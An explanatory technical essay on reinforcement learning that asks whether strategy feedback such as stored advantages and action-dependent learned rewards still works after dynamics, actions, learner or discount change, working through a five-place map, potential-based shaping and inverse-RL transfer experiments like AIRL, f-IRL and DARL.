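# Does feedback about how to do a task still work when the environment changes?

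## Goals, strategies and what it means for an environment to change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to behave from numerical signals about how well it is doing. Some of these signals are goal feedback, which is about the outcomes someone wants. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a point for every can it picks up, however it gets there. Other signals are strategy feedback, which is about which actions or plans are good. A trainer might press a button to approve of a left turn, or an expert might mark one line of a proof as a good step. Strategy feedback depends on the surroundings and the learner it was given for, so turning left is good advice only while the left-hand corridor leads to the cans.

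Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* argues that reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. Knowledge about how to play belongs in the learner's initial policy or initial value estimates.

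Goals and strategies can be hard to tell apart in practice. The same chapter describes a robot arm that loses a little reward whenever its motion is jerky. If the arm's owner cares about smoothness for its own sake, the penalty is part of the goal. If the owner only wants fast work, and jerkiness slows this arm down, the penalty is strategy feedback and could be wrong for a different arm.

### Reward, value and advantage

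The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner, or agent, observes a state *s*, picks an action *a*, and receives a reward *r* as it moves to the next state s′. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, while setting γ = 1 removes discounting and suits tasks that end.

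A map with five places is enough for an example. The agent starts at S and has to reach G, where the task ends. The short route is S→A→G and the long one is S→B→C→G. From A, B or C, the agent can also step back the way it came. Each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting.

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state *s* under policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action *a* first and following π afterwards. An asterisk marks the values of an optimal policy, one that does at least as well as any other from every state. The optimal advantage is the difference between the two:

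A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

At S, moving to B costs one step and leaves two more to go, so Q* is −3. The best the agent can do from S is −2. Moving to B therefore has an advantage of −1, and moving to A has an advantage of 0. The whole map looks like this:

| State | V* | Best move (advantage 0) | Other move and its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −2 | to A | to B: −1 |
| A | −1 | to G | back to S: −2 |
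| B | −2 | to C | back to S: −1 |
| C | −1 | to G | back to B: −2 |

The idea goes back to a technical report by Baird (1993), *Advantage Updating*. Baird wanted a method for very short time steps, where a single action hardly changes the total return and noise can easily hide the differences between action values. In simulations with noise or small time steps, learning advantages directly was more than 100,000 times faster than Q-learning, the standard method for estimating Q*. Baird's formula, which *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits* reproduces, also divides the difference by the length of the time step, so it matches the formula above when that length is 1. Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994) explain in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* that the best action scores zero because it has no advantage over itself, and every worse action scores below zero. Reversing the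 sign gives an action's regret, which is the return the agent gives up by taking it.

One can also measure advantage against a policy that is not optimal. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) as measuring whether an action is better than the policy's default behavior. A move can have a positive advantage by this measure even if its optimal advantage is negative. Suppose a novice always moves from S to A, but at A steps back to S half the time, while from B and C it always goes straight on. Its value is −3 at A and −4 at S. Moving from S to B has a value of Q^π(S,B) = −3, so the move has an advantage of +1 under the novice's policy, although its optimal advantage is −1.

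Advantages are a routine part of training. Schulman and colleagues' method makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It keeps making new estimates of the advantages from the current policy's experience, so they have little time to go out of date. A problem arises when somebody stores such scores, or collects them from people at some expense, and wants to keep using them after something has changed.

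### Three uses of an old signal

The simplest use is to act greedily, taking the action with the highest old score in each state. This needs no planning or practice in the new environment.

The alternative, re-optimising, treats the old scores as rewards. The agent plans or trains again in the new environment to find the policy with the largest total score. People can do this by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines systems that learn a reward function from human choices between pairs of behaviour clips. The usual algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. If they in fact prefer the clip with less regret, the algorithm learns an approximation of A*, which the next stage of training then maximises as though it were a reward.

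Or the agent can add the old signal to a reward that still states the goal. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, do this with a model of a human trainer's approval. Only the task's own reward defines optimal behaviour, and the approval model supplies "guidance but not an objective". They compare four ways of mixing it in:

- add the predicted approval, times a weight β, to the reward;
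- add it to the action values, both when learning and when choosing;
- add it to the action values only when choosing;
- let the approval model pick the action outright with probability β, and leave the agent to choose the rest of the time.

In the experiments where human training came first, β shrank with each episode for three of the four, so the advice gradually lost influence and the task reward took over.

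As long as nothing has changed, greedy action and re-optimising produce the same policies. Knox and colleagues prove this for exact advantages. The best available score in every state is 0, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy collects exactly 0 only if it takes a top-scoring action every time. The optimal policies for the scores are therefore the greedy ones, whatever the discount, and re-optimising only wastes computation.

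The argument holds under any dynamics, as long as the table of scores by state and action still gives every state an available action worth 0. If the dynamics change and the table stays the same, planning with the table can at best recover the old policy, however accurately the planner models the new dynamics.

### When the dynamics change

A wall now blocks the move from A to G. The agent can still try the move, but it stays in A and the attempt counts as a step, as before. The true reward has not changed, and an agent that plans with it goes through B and C for a return of −3. The value of A falls from −1 to −4 because the agent must now go back through S to reach G.

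A greedy agent with the old table walks to A and pushes at the wall forever, and so does an agent that re-optimises the table. The move to A and every push score 0, while the route that works starts with a move to B, which scores −1. More training can't fix this, because the agent is already maximising the signal it has. Discounting doesn't help either, because zeros add up to zero at any discount.

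If the agent adds the table to the true reward, each push again gives −1. Pushing for ever then totals minus infinity, while the working route totals −3 − 1 = −4, so the agent takes the working route. If the door were only half closed and getting from A to G took three pushes on average, the true reward would average −4 on the short route and −3 on the long one. Giving the advice more weight than the true reward would then make the agent return to the short route, even though it is slower.

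Whether the signal still works here depends largely on how it was stored. The table gives "go to G when at A" a fixed score, wherever the attempt ends up. *Subjective functions* (2025) notes that the advantage is also the expected value of the temporal-difference error, which is the reward for a step, plus the value of the state it led to, minus the value of the state it left. Someone who kept the old values as well as the scores could apply this formula to what really happens at the wall. A push would then score −1 + (−1) − (−1) = −1, which is the right penalty for a wasted step. Potential-based shaping, which adds advice to a reward without changing which policy is best, uses sums of this form.

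Learned scores are never quite exact, and small errors can matter a great deal in a place like A. Knox and colleagues point to loops, which are sequences of behaviour that end in the state where they began. If the learned scores around some loop add up to more than zero, an agent that maximises them without discounting will circle forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, it will finish the task. Pushing at the wall is a loop of one step, so an error of +0.1 in that entry would make the agent keep pushing forever. With an error of −0.1, the agent would go round through B, but only by luck.

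*Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) describes this kind of change in the standard way for transfer research. It keeps the states, actions and reward function the same and changes the mapping from state and action to next state. It also assumes that the value function stays the same, which is a much stronger assumption and is false on the map, where the wall changes the values of both S and A. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes changes in dynamics from changes in reward, and treats whether the agent can practise in the new setting as a separate question. In zero-shot generalisation the agent must perform immediately in the new setting, while in transfer learning it usually gets several episodes to adjust. Greedy use of an old signal fits the zero-shot case. The other two uses require either practice or a model of the new environment that is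 good enough to plan with.

How large a change must be to harm a policy depends on where it occurs. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that even slight changes, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, which seems too strong as a general rule. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) derives a condition under which a near-optimal policy stays near-optimal. In practice, this condition requires the dynamics to be very similar in the states that matter. On the map, a wall between C and B that stops only the step back would leave every recommended move as good as before, while a wall between A and G would ruin the policy, even though each wall changes only one transition.

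### When the actions or tools change

Suppose instead that the agent sees the wall, and "go to G" is removed from the actions available at A. The only move left there is back to S, with an old score of −2. The greedy agent still goes to A, because that move scores 0 in its table, then steps back to S and repeats the loop forever. The re-optimising agent takes the route through B, at −1, because going to A now leads to a loss of 2. The old scores lead this agent to the right route, and the only difference from the earlier case is that the environment removed the useless action instead of letting it fail.

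New tools raise the opposite problem. If an agent gets a device that jumps from S to G in one step, the best return from S improves from −2 to −1. Measured against the old values, the jump has an advantage of −1 + 0 − (−2) = +1. The old table has no entry for the jump, and no valid entry could show how good it is, because an optimal advantage is never above 0. If the learner fills the gap with 0, the jump only ties with the old short route, and if it uses anything lower, it won't use the device.

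The outcomes for the three cases, with the old table added at equal weight in the last column, are as follows:

| Change | Best true return from S | Acting greedily | Re-optimising | Adding to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The move A→G fails and the agent stays in A | −3 | pushes for ever | pushes for ever | −3 |
| The move A→G is no longer on offer | −3 | goes back and forth between S and A for ever | −3 | −3 |
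| A new jump S→G, entered in the table as 0 | −1 | −1 or −2, a tie | −1 or −2, a tie | −1 |

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a more familiar example, a hole of golf in which each stroke carries a penalty of 1. A player with only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, but a player who also has a driver can finish in three, with two drives and a putt. The goal and the hole stay the same, but advice for playing with only a putter is much less useful once the player has a driver.

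### When the learner changes, or the horizon does

A change in the learner's abilities is harder to classify. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests learned rewards when the agent's dynamics change and when the environment's dynamics change, with the same goal in both cases. In the formal model, these are largely the same kind of change. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot alter at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and a person's muscles, so a weak motor is part of the environment's dynamics.

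The last thing that can change on the learner's side is its policy, which can improve while everything else stays the same. For example, a coach who knows that the novice wavers at A is right to send it through B, with a score of +1. Once the novice stops wavering, the same advice adds a step each time, so the score should be −1, even though the map hasn't changed. If the coach had given optimal advantages from the start, they would have stayed correct as the novice improved, but they would have been worse for it while it still wavered, because they would have sent it to A. A language model's policy changes with every training update, so a score for one of its steps can go out of date while the problem stays the same.

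The last thing that can change is the discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows how this can change the best action even when the dynamics and rewards stay the same. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left and going right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 and then 2, so each round trip is worth 1 to the left and 2γ to the right. The agent should go left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 the two are equally good. Going right has an advantage of −1 at γ = 0 but 0 at γ = 0.9, where going left has an advantage of −0.8.

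A shorter horizon can also erase the difference between a better move and a worse one. If the agent on the five-place map has only two steps left, every pair of moves from S gives a total reward of −2, and the score for going to B changes from −1 to 0. Even so, advantages tend to change less than values do when the number of remaining steps changes. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that they should, because an advantage is a relative measure and a state's value is an absolute one. The paper therefore trains its policy network to predict advantages, and reports better performance in test environments.

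Schulman and colleagues write an action's advantage as the sum of the differences it makes to the expected reward now, one step later, two steps later and so on, with each term shrunk by another factor of the discount γ. Terms much further off than 1/(1−γ) steps contribute almost nothing. At γ = 0.99 that is about a hundred steps, so a score computed with this discount carries almost no information about consequences a thousand steps away. That may not matter in a task where every mistake shows within a minute, but if the same score is used in a longer task, an action can look harmless when all of its harm comes late.

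## The view that only goals carry over

The case for goal feedback starts from a general claim about rewards. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function, rather than the policy or the value function, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". On the five-place map, the reward is a single number, −1 per step, which is still correct after the wall goes up between A and G. The table of advantages has eight entries, and the wall makes five of them wrong.

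Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program for winning, not for capturing pieces. Their advice is about a game with fixed rules, but the argument for it gets stronger if the rules can change. In the chess variant crazyhouse, a player who captures a piece may later place it on the board as their own. Checkmate still wins, so a reward for winning needs no revision, but the usual piece values, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, are no longer accurate.

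An agent given only a goal learns more slowly, because it has to work out the means again when the environment changes. In 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning needed less experience when its reward was the exact optimal advantage than when it was the true reward. People who hold that only goals carry over accept slower learning to get a signal that stays correct.

### How a learner can copy the policy and miss the goal

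Often nobody can write the reward down, so the learner has to infer it from an expert's behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, an expert who walks from S to A to G may dislike long walks, or may like moving to A.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how an efficient form of IRL can end up rewarding the moves themselves. Their method, AIRL, alternates between two kinds of training. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. The learner then trains on a reward that is high for steps that look like the expert's, and the cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. In its simplest version the discriminator has the form

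D(s,a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert, π is the learner's current policy, and f is the function that training adjusts. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, π equals the expert's policy π*, and the best possible discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. That requires e^f to equal π(a|s), so f is log π*, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. If the expert at S goes to A nine times in ten, f is −0.11 for that move and −2.30 for the move to B.

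This logarithm is a kind of advantage. AIRL assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, so it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. Taking logarithms gives log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where both values include the bonus. The best move scored exactly 0 in the table for the five-place map, but here the best move scores slightly below 0 unless the expert always takes it.

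Fu and colleagues call this a "heavily entangled" reward, because it judges each action by what the best policy did in the training environment.

### Planning with old advantages in a new environment

The proof by Knox and colleagues implies that re-optimising exact advantages reproduces the old policy wherever its actions remain available. Re-optimising log π* with the unpredictability bonus also reproduces the expert's action probabilities. An agent trained with this bonus values a state at log Σ e^Q, summed over the actions. If every later state is worth 0, Q equals log π*, so the state's value is the logarithm of the sum of the expert's probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. A value of 0 everywhere is therefore consistent, and with discounting it is the only solution. The agent still goes to A nine times in ten, as the expert did, wherever that move now leads.

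It is also possible to calculate how far the old scores are off. An optimal advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the old values as the potential:

A*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_old[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

In a new environment, a correct shaping term would use the state that the action leads to now. The table still uses the old destination, so it overstates the score by

γ (E_old[V*(s′)] − E_new[V*(s′)])

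The agent effectively receives the reward for arriving where the move used to lead. At the wall, a push scores 0 when it should score −1, so the error is 0 − (−1) = 1. The error is zero for a move that still leads where it used to.

This also explains why the re-optimising agent found the right route when the move from A to G disappeared from the list of actions. None of the remaining moves had changed, so the table was still the true reward plus a correct shaping term. By the same reasoning, if a change to any task only removes actions, re-optimising exact advantages gives the same policy as re-optimising the true reward.

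The claim that only goals carry over is therefore too strong, at least for exact advantages. In practice, the difficulty is that the agent also needs accurate scores for poor moves, because it relies on them once the best move is no longer available. Demonstrations from a good expert contain few poor moves, so a table learned from them is least reliable for those moves.

### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

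Fu and colleagues define the kind of reward they want as follows. A learned reward r′ is disentangled, with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics, if r′ and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. To learn one, they split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the state, and h is a potential. If the environment is deterministic, its true reward depends only on the state, and its dynamics meet a certain condition, then training to the optimum makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant, and h equal to the optimal value function, V*, plus a constant. The strategic information is then in h, so anyone who wants to reuse the reward keeps g and discards h.

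Two theorems support this design. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the training dynamics meet the same condition, called decomposability. Under these assumptions, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy in training equals the true reward up to a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics. Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

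The proof of Theorem 5.2 uses a three-state example, which can be pictured as a hall with two buttons. Button *a* leads to a good room, worth +1 per visit, and button *b* leads to a bad room, worth −1. The agent returns to the hall from either room. Rewarding the agent +1 for pressing *a* and −1 for pressing *b* produces the same behaviour as rewarding it for the rooms. If somebody swaps the wiring, so that *a* leads to the bad room and *b* to the good one, an agent rewarded for the rooms learns to press *b*, while an agent rewarded for the buttons keeps pressing *a* and visits the bad room for ever.

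The example rules out rewards tied to actions, but the theorem's wording is too broad because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. The true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches, has the same optimal policy as the true reward under any dynamics, so it is disentangled even though it isn't state-only. The harm comes from storing the reward in a table of states and actions, which fixes s′ as the state each action led to under the old dynamics.

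Decomposability depends on which states can follow which. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition holds if chains of these links connect all the states. On the five-place map, S leads to A or B, A leads to S or G, B leads to S or C, and C leads to B or G. This links A with B, S with G, S with C, and B with G. These links connect all five places, so the condition holds.

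Adding one more place, D, between C and G breaks it. The states now fall into two groups, {A, B, D} and {S, C, G}, and every move before the end of the task crosses from one group to the other. Suppose the learned reward is +1 at A, B and D, −3 at S and C, and 0 at G. The short route from S still totals −2 and the long one −4, as they do under the true reward of −1 per step. Every route from A, B or D totals 2 more than under the true reward, so the best choice there stays the same too, and no demonstration on this map could reveal the error. But if a wall now blocks the move from A to G, each push at the wall earns +1 and the agent pushes forever, so a state-only reward can fail as badly as the old table.

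If the agent had been able to wait in place during training, the two groups would have merged, which would have shown that the reward was false. Fu and colleagues mention adding such a move as one way to meet the condition, and say that all the environments in their experiments meet it.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call decomposability "overly restrictive" and instead propose a condition on the transition matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the optimal policy. The condition is that P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has rank one less than the number of states. They use random matrix theory to show that large random transition matrices satisfy this condition with high probability.

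The rank test is too weak to replace decomposability. The six-place map passes it, because the optimal policy leads to G from everywhere and the rank is 5, yet the false reward above still fits. The proof shows that the potential must be constant if the learned and true rewards are equal, but whether they are equal is the question. The conclusion still holds for random matrices, for a simpler reason. When every entry is positive, any state can lead to any other in one step, so all states are linked. A robot or a walker in a maze can reach only nearby states in one step, so results for such matrices provide little information about these cases.

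The constant in "up to a constant" can also change what the agent should do. Adding 2 to every reward on the five-place map turns −1 per step into +1. If rewards stop at G, the agent now does best by never arriving. The constant doesn't change the best behavior if the agent keeps receiving G's reward, also raised by 2, after it arrives. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that many implementations, including AIRL's, leave out these final states and so fix their reward at 0, which biases what the learner infers. The paper's own version learns a reward for them.

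### The transfer tests of 2017

Fu and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated tasks. They used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a reward from an expert's behaviour in one environment, then trained an agent on that reward in another. The expert was itself an agent trained on the true reward, which the IRL methods had no access to.

The cleanest test used randomly generated tasks with 16 states and four actions. The reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 otherwise. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. With a reward that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. The researchers then drew new transitions. An agent using the state-only reward performed optimally, while one using the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing at random. The derivation above predicts this, since the second agent copies a policy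 for the old transitions that doesn't help with the new ones.

In the maze test, a point had to reach a target by going round a wall. The way round was on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the target consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. A policy copied directly from training scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier IRL method that compares whole trajectories instead of single steps, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of about −7.4 in both mazes for agents trained on the true reward.

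The third test changed the learner's body. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to run forwards, and then the researchers shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The healthy ant had run sideways, but with the state-only reward the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. The table gives average scores on the disabled ant, including two from a later study.

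| What the disabled ant received | Score |
|---|---|
| The healthy ant's policy, copied | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 |
| f-IRL reward, state-only (2020) | 141.1 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL reward, state-only (2020) | 145.5 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy failed to move the ant forward, so the learned goal carried over far better than the learned behaviour. But a policy trained on the AIRL reward scored only 41% of what one trained on the true reward did. GAN-GCL's result also shows that a state-only reward isn't enough. The method had already learned poorly on the healthy ant, scoring 460.6 against the expert's 1537.9, so it had no good reward to transfer.

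The maze and the ant are both hard tests for advantages learned in the old environment, because the same commands are available but their effects change. The point in the maze can still push towards the left-hand gap. The ant's disabled joints still accept commands, but *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that each command produces about 150 times less force than before. Exact advantages can still work when actions are removed, but neither test removes any.

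State-only rewards also led to lower scores in the original environments. On the HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1839.8 with a state-action one. The gap was smaller on the healthy ant, at 1089.3 against 1238.6. A designer who expects no change in the environment would therefore choose the state-action reward, although it is more entangled with the environment's dynamics.

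### Attempts to repeat and improve on the result

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) also learn a state-only reward, but they do it by adjusting the reward until an agent trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert does. On the disabled ant, their method scored 141.1, and maximum-entropy IRL, an older method they ran as a baseline, scored 145.5. With up to 50 demonstrations, the best run of f-IRL reached 232.5. These results support the general claim that a state-only reward can still work after the agent's body changes.

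They give less support to AIRL itself. Ni and colleagues also ran AIRL on this task, but write that they "couldn't match the performance reported", and their comparison uses the original paper's figure of 130.3. Their version replaced the original training algorithm with a newer one, soft actor-critic (SAC). On three of four standard robots, it earned almost none of the expert's return, even after heavy tuning.

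Ni and colleagues also trained a new agent from scratch on each learned reward, in the same environment where the reward was learned. On HalfCheetah, the agent trained on the AIRL reward earned −0.03 times the expert's return, while the one trained on the f-IRL reward earned 1.02 times. Since the dynamics hadn't changed, entanglement can't explain the AIRL reward's failure. Without this control, researchers can easily attribute a failed transfer to the new environment when the reward was already useless in the old one.

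*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which also used SAC, reports mixed results over ten runs. Its learned reward usually led the point round the moved wall. Results differed widely between runs, but less so when the agent started from varied positions. On the disabled ant, the learned reward failed. The paper suggests that the particular leg sizes in the original test may have made relearning easier, but does not settle the question. It reports that an agent with the true reward averaged 1089 on the disabled ant. If the two set-ups are comparable, the 315.5 in the table is far below what the disabled ant can reach, and the learned rewards are further from the true one than the 2017 comparison suggests.

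Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, offer an explanation for rewards that fail even in the environment where they were learned. Late in training, the discriminator is trained only on a learner that is nearly as good as the expert, and it loses the ability to recognise bad behaviour. In their HalfCheetah experiment with a related imitation method, the final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good behaviour. A new agent begins with poor behaviour, so such a reward misguides it from the start. Fu and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2017 and mixed in examples from the previous 20 rounds of training to reduce it. Luo and colleagues save a discriminator every five rounds and average the rewards from all the saved discriminators.

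Their method, DARL, deals with entanglement separately. The reward can depend on actions, but the state and the action first pass through two encoders. Training penalises the encoders for keeping information that helps predict the next state, so the discriminator cannot easily reward an action for where it used to lead.

They tested this on four simulated robots with 20 gravity values drawn from roughly half to nearly twice normal strength. Their measure, reward consistency, is the share of training updates for which the learned reward and the true reward agree on whether the policy improved. DARL scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on the four robots. State-only AIRL scored between 0.29 and 0.61, on average no better than chance.

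The most useful result about transfer comes from a comparison in DARL. Without the penalty on next-state information, the HalfCheetah still learned under normal gravity but learned nothing under altered gravity. The discriminators were averaged the same way in both cases, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that entanglement impairs transfer in practice, although it comes from only one robot. Too large a penalty also hurt performance, because the encoders then discarded information needed for the reward.

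Zhang and colleagues attribute AIRL's poor transfer to the training algorithm. SAC learns partly from stored experience of earlier policies, which they argue makes the learned reward unstable. They recommend using PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, while the reward is being learned, and then SAC in the new environment. Their explanation fits the two failures on the ant, where SAC replaced the original algorithm, but not the gravity tests, where Luo and colleagues used PPO and state-only AIRL still did badly. The choice of algorithm may well matter, but it can't fully explain the poor transfer.

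### Goals that concern actions

A state-only reward can't express every goal. The owner of a robot arm may care about smooth motion for its own sake, and someone who hires a salesperson may want sales without lies, even when a lie couldn't be detected from the outcome. Luo and colleagues call the state-only assumption too strict for this reason. Standard versions of the running-robot tasks also penalize effort, which depends on the robot's actions. This may partly explain why the state-only reward did so much worse on the HalfCheetah.

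Theorem 5.2 does not answer this objection, because its proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. A true reward that depends on actions is still disentangled, since any reward has the same optimal policy as itself. The theory therefore does not show that a goal about actions would fail to carry over.

Such a goal is hard to recognise. An expert who presses button *a* all day may like the good room or may like pressing *a*, and watching for longer in the same building won't show which. Watching the same expert after somebody has swapped the wiring would, which is why some researchers prefer to learn from several environments. With only one environment, the learner has to assume something about goals. AIRL assumes that they concern states. DARL penalises anything that predicts the next state, and button *a* predicts it perfectly, so the penalty would tend to remove a real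 liking for the button along with the entanglement.

Another option is to make the last action part of the state, so that a reward for states can penalise actions such as lying or jerking the arm. But this also creates states that never occurred in training. If each state records the previous place and the last move, then "was at A, tried to go to G, still at A" occurs only after the wall goes up. The demonstrations don't constrain its reward, so the learner has to estimate it from similar states. If the most similar one is "was at A, tried to go to G, now at G", the agent again earns a high reward for pushing at the wall.

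A person who writes the reward by hand knows why each part of it is there. The arm's owner can drop the penalty for jerky motion when switching to a new arm if that penalty was only strategy feedback.

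## Strategy feedback as advice added to a stated goal

The owner of the robot arm can keep the penalty for jerky motion as a hint alongside a reward for finished work. The penalty will speed up learning on any arm that jerkiness slows down. On this view, strategy feedback carries over well as long as a stated goal still decides which behaviour is best. The danger is that the hint itself changes which behaviour is best, as it did on the five-place map when the door was half closed and the advice had too much weight.

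The standard example of a bonus reward that leads to the wrong behaviour is a simulated bicycle from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a short row of places. The agent loses 1 for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards it. A step forward therefore earns 2 overall and a step back loses 1, so an agent can collect an unlimited total by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

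### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. Each state gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and every step from s to s′ earns an extra

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that a policy is optimal for the reward with this bonus exactly when it is optimal for the original reward. In Klassen's row of places, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give a bonus of 3 for a step forward, but they take 3 away for a step back. Going back and forth now loses 2 each time.

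The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which the optimal action values satisfy:

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′,a′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, so that task's optimal action values are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). The bonus shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged.

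The proof uses the dynamics only through the average E and works for any dynamics, so the theorem still holds after they change, even if somebody chose Φ for the old environment. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to every policy. A policy that falls 2 short of the optimum with the bonus also falls 2 short without it. This matters because learners often stop before they reach the optimum.

In tasks without discounting, the potential of the final state must also be 0, and the standard proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches that state. On the five-place map, an agent can avoid G forever, but the conclusion still holds because the total penalty for an endless path is unlimited with or without the bonus.

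The discount factor γ in the bonus must also match the agent's. If the agent's γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 but the bonus still uses 0.9, the reward for entering each state s′ is off by (0.9 − 0.99)Φ(s′), which is −0.9 if the potential Φ(s′) is 10. This can change the optimal policy, so raising γ to lengthen the horizon requires a new bonus even if the potentials stay the same.

Ng and colleagues also show that only potential-based bonuses are safe unless the designer knows more about the task. Without discounting, bonuses that add up to 0 around every loop are differences of some potential. Any other bonuses add up to more or less than 0 around some loop, and one can construct a task in which that surplus or deficit changes the best decision. Such bonuses may have been harmless in the old environment, but only because no such decision came up there.

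### Computing the bonus afresh or storing it

The theorem is consistent with the warning from Fu and colleagues that shaped rewards can fail when the dynamics change. Their warning applies to a bonus stored for each state and action, which still uses the potential of the state that the action used to lead to. The theorem covers a bonus that the agent computes from the state it actually reaches.

The five-place map shows the difference. Let Φ be the old optimal values. After the wall goes up between A and G, the two ways of keeping the same advice give these scores:

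| Move | Stored before the wall | Computed from the state reached |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 0 |
| A towards G (a push at the wall) | 0 | −1 |
| A back to S | −2 | −2 |
| S to B | −1 | −1 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to G | 0 | 0 |

Only the score for the push differs. With the fresh scores, each push gets −1, so the route through B, which totals −1, now beats pushing forever. The potentials for S and A are out of date, but the route that scores best is still the right one.

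The agent has to look ahead to find it. An agent that picks whichever action has the highest immediate score still walks to A and pushes forever, because pushing lowers the score by 1 and going back lowers it by 2.

Old potentials can still reduce planning after the environment changes. Suppose an agent at S adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and picks the path with the highest total. To find the best route without a bonus, it must look three steps ahead before the wall goes up and four afterwards. With the old values as potentials, it must look one step ahead before the wall goes up and three afterwards. The advice still helps after the change, but it saves one step instead of two.

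### What a bad potential costs

A bad potential can still make learning much slower. Konidaris and Barto (2005) note in *Autonomous Shaping* that Wiewiora showed adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with the potentials as its value estimates. If those estimates are wrong, the learner has to correct them through experience.

Suppose the wall is up and someone has set the potential of A 100 too high. A Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates for the shaped reward at 0, always chooses the action with the highest estimate, and replaces each estimate completely with its newest result. It will spend more than 200 steps pushing at the wall and walking between S and A before it switches to the route through B. With an error of a million, this would take more than two million steps, so a guarantee that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy would be of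 little use.

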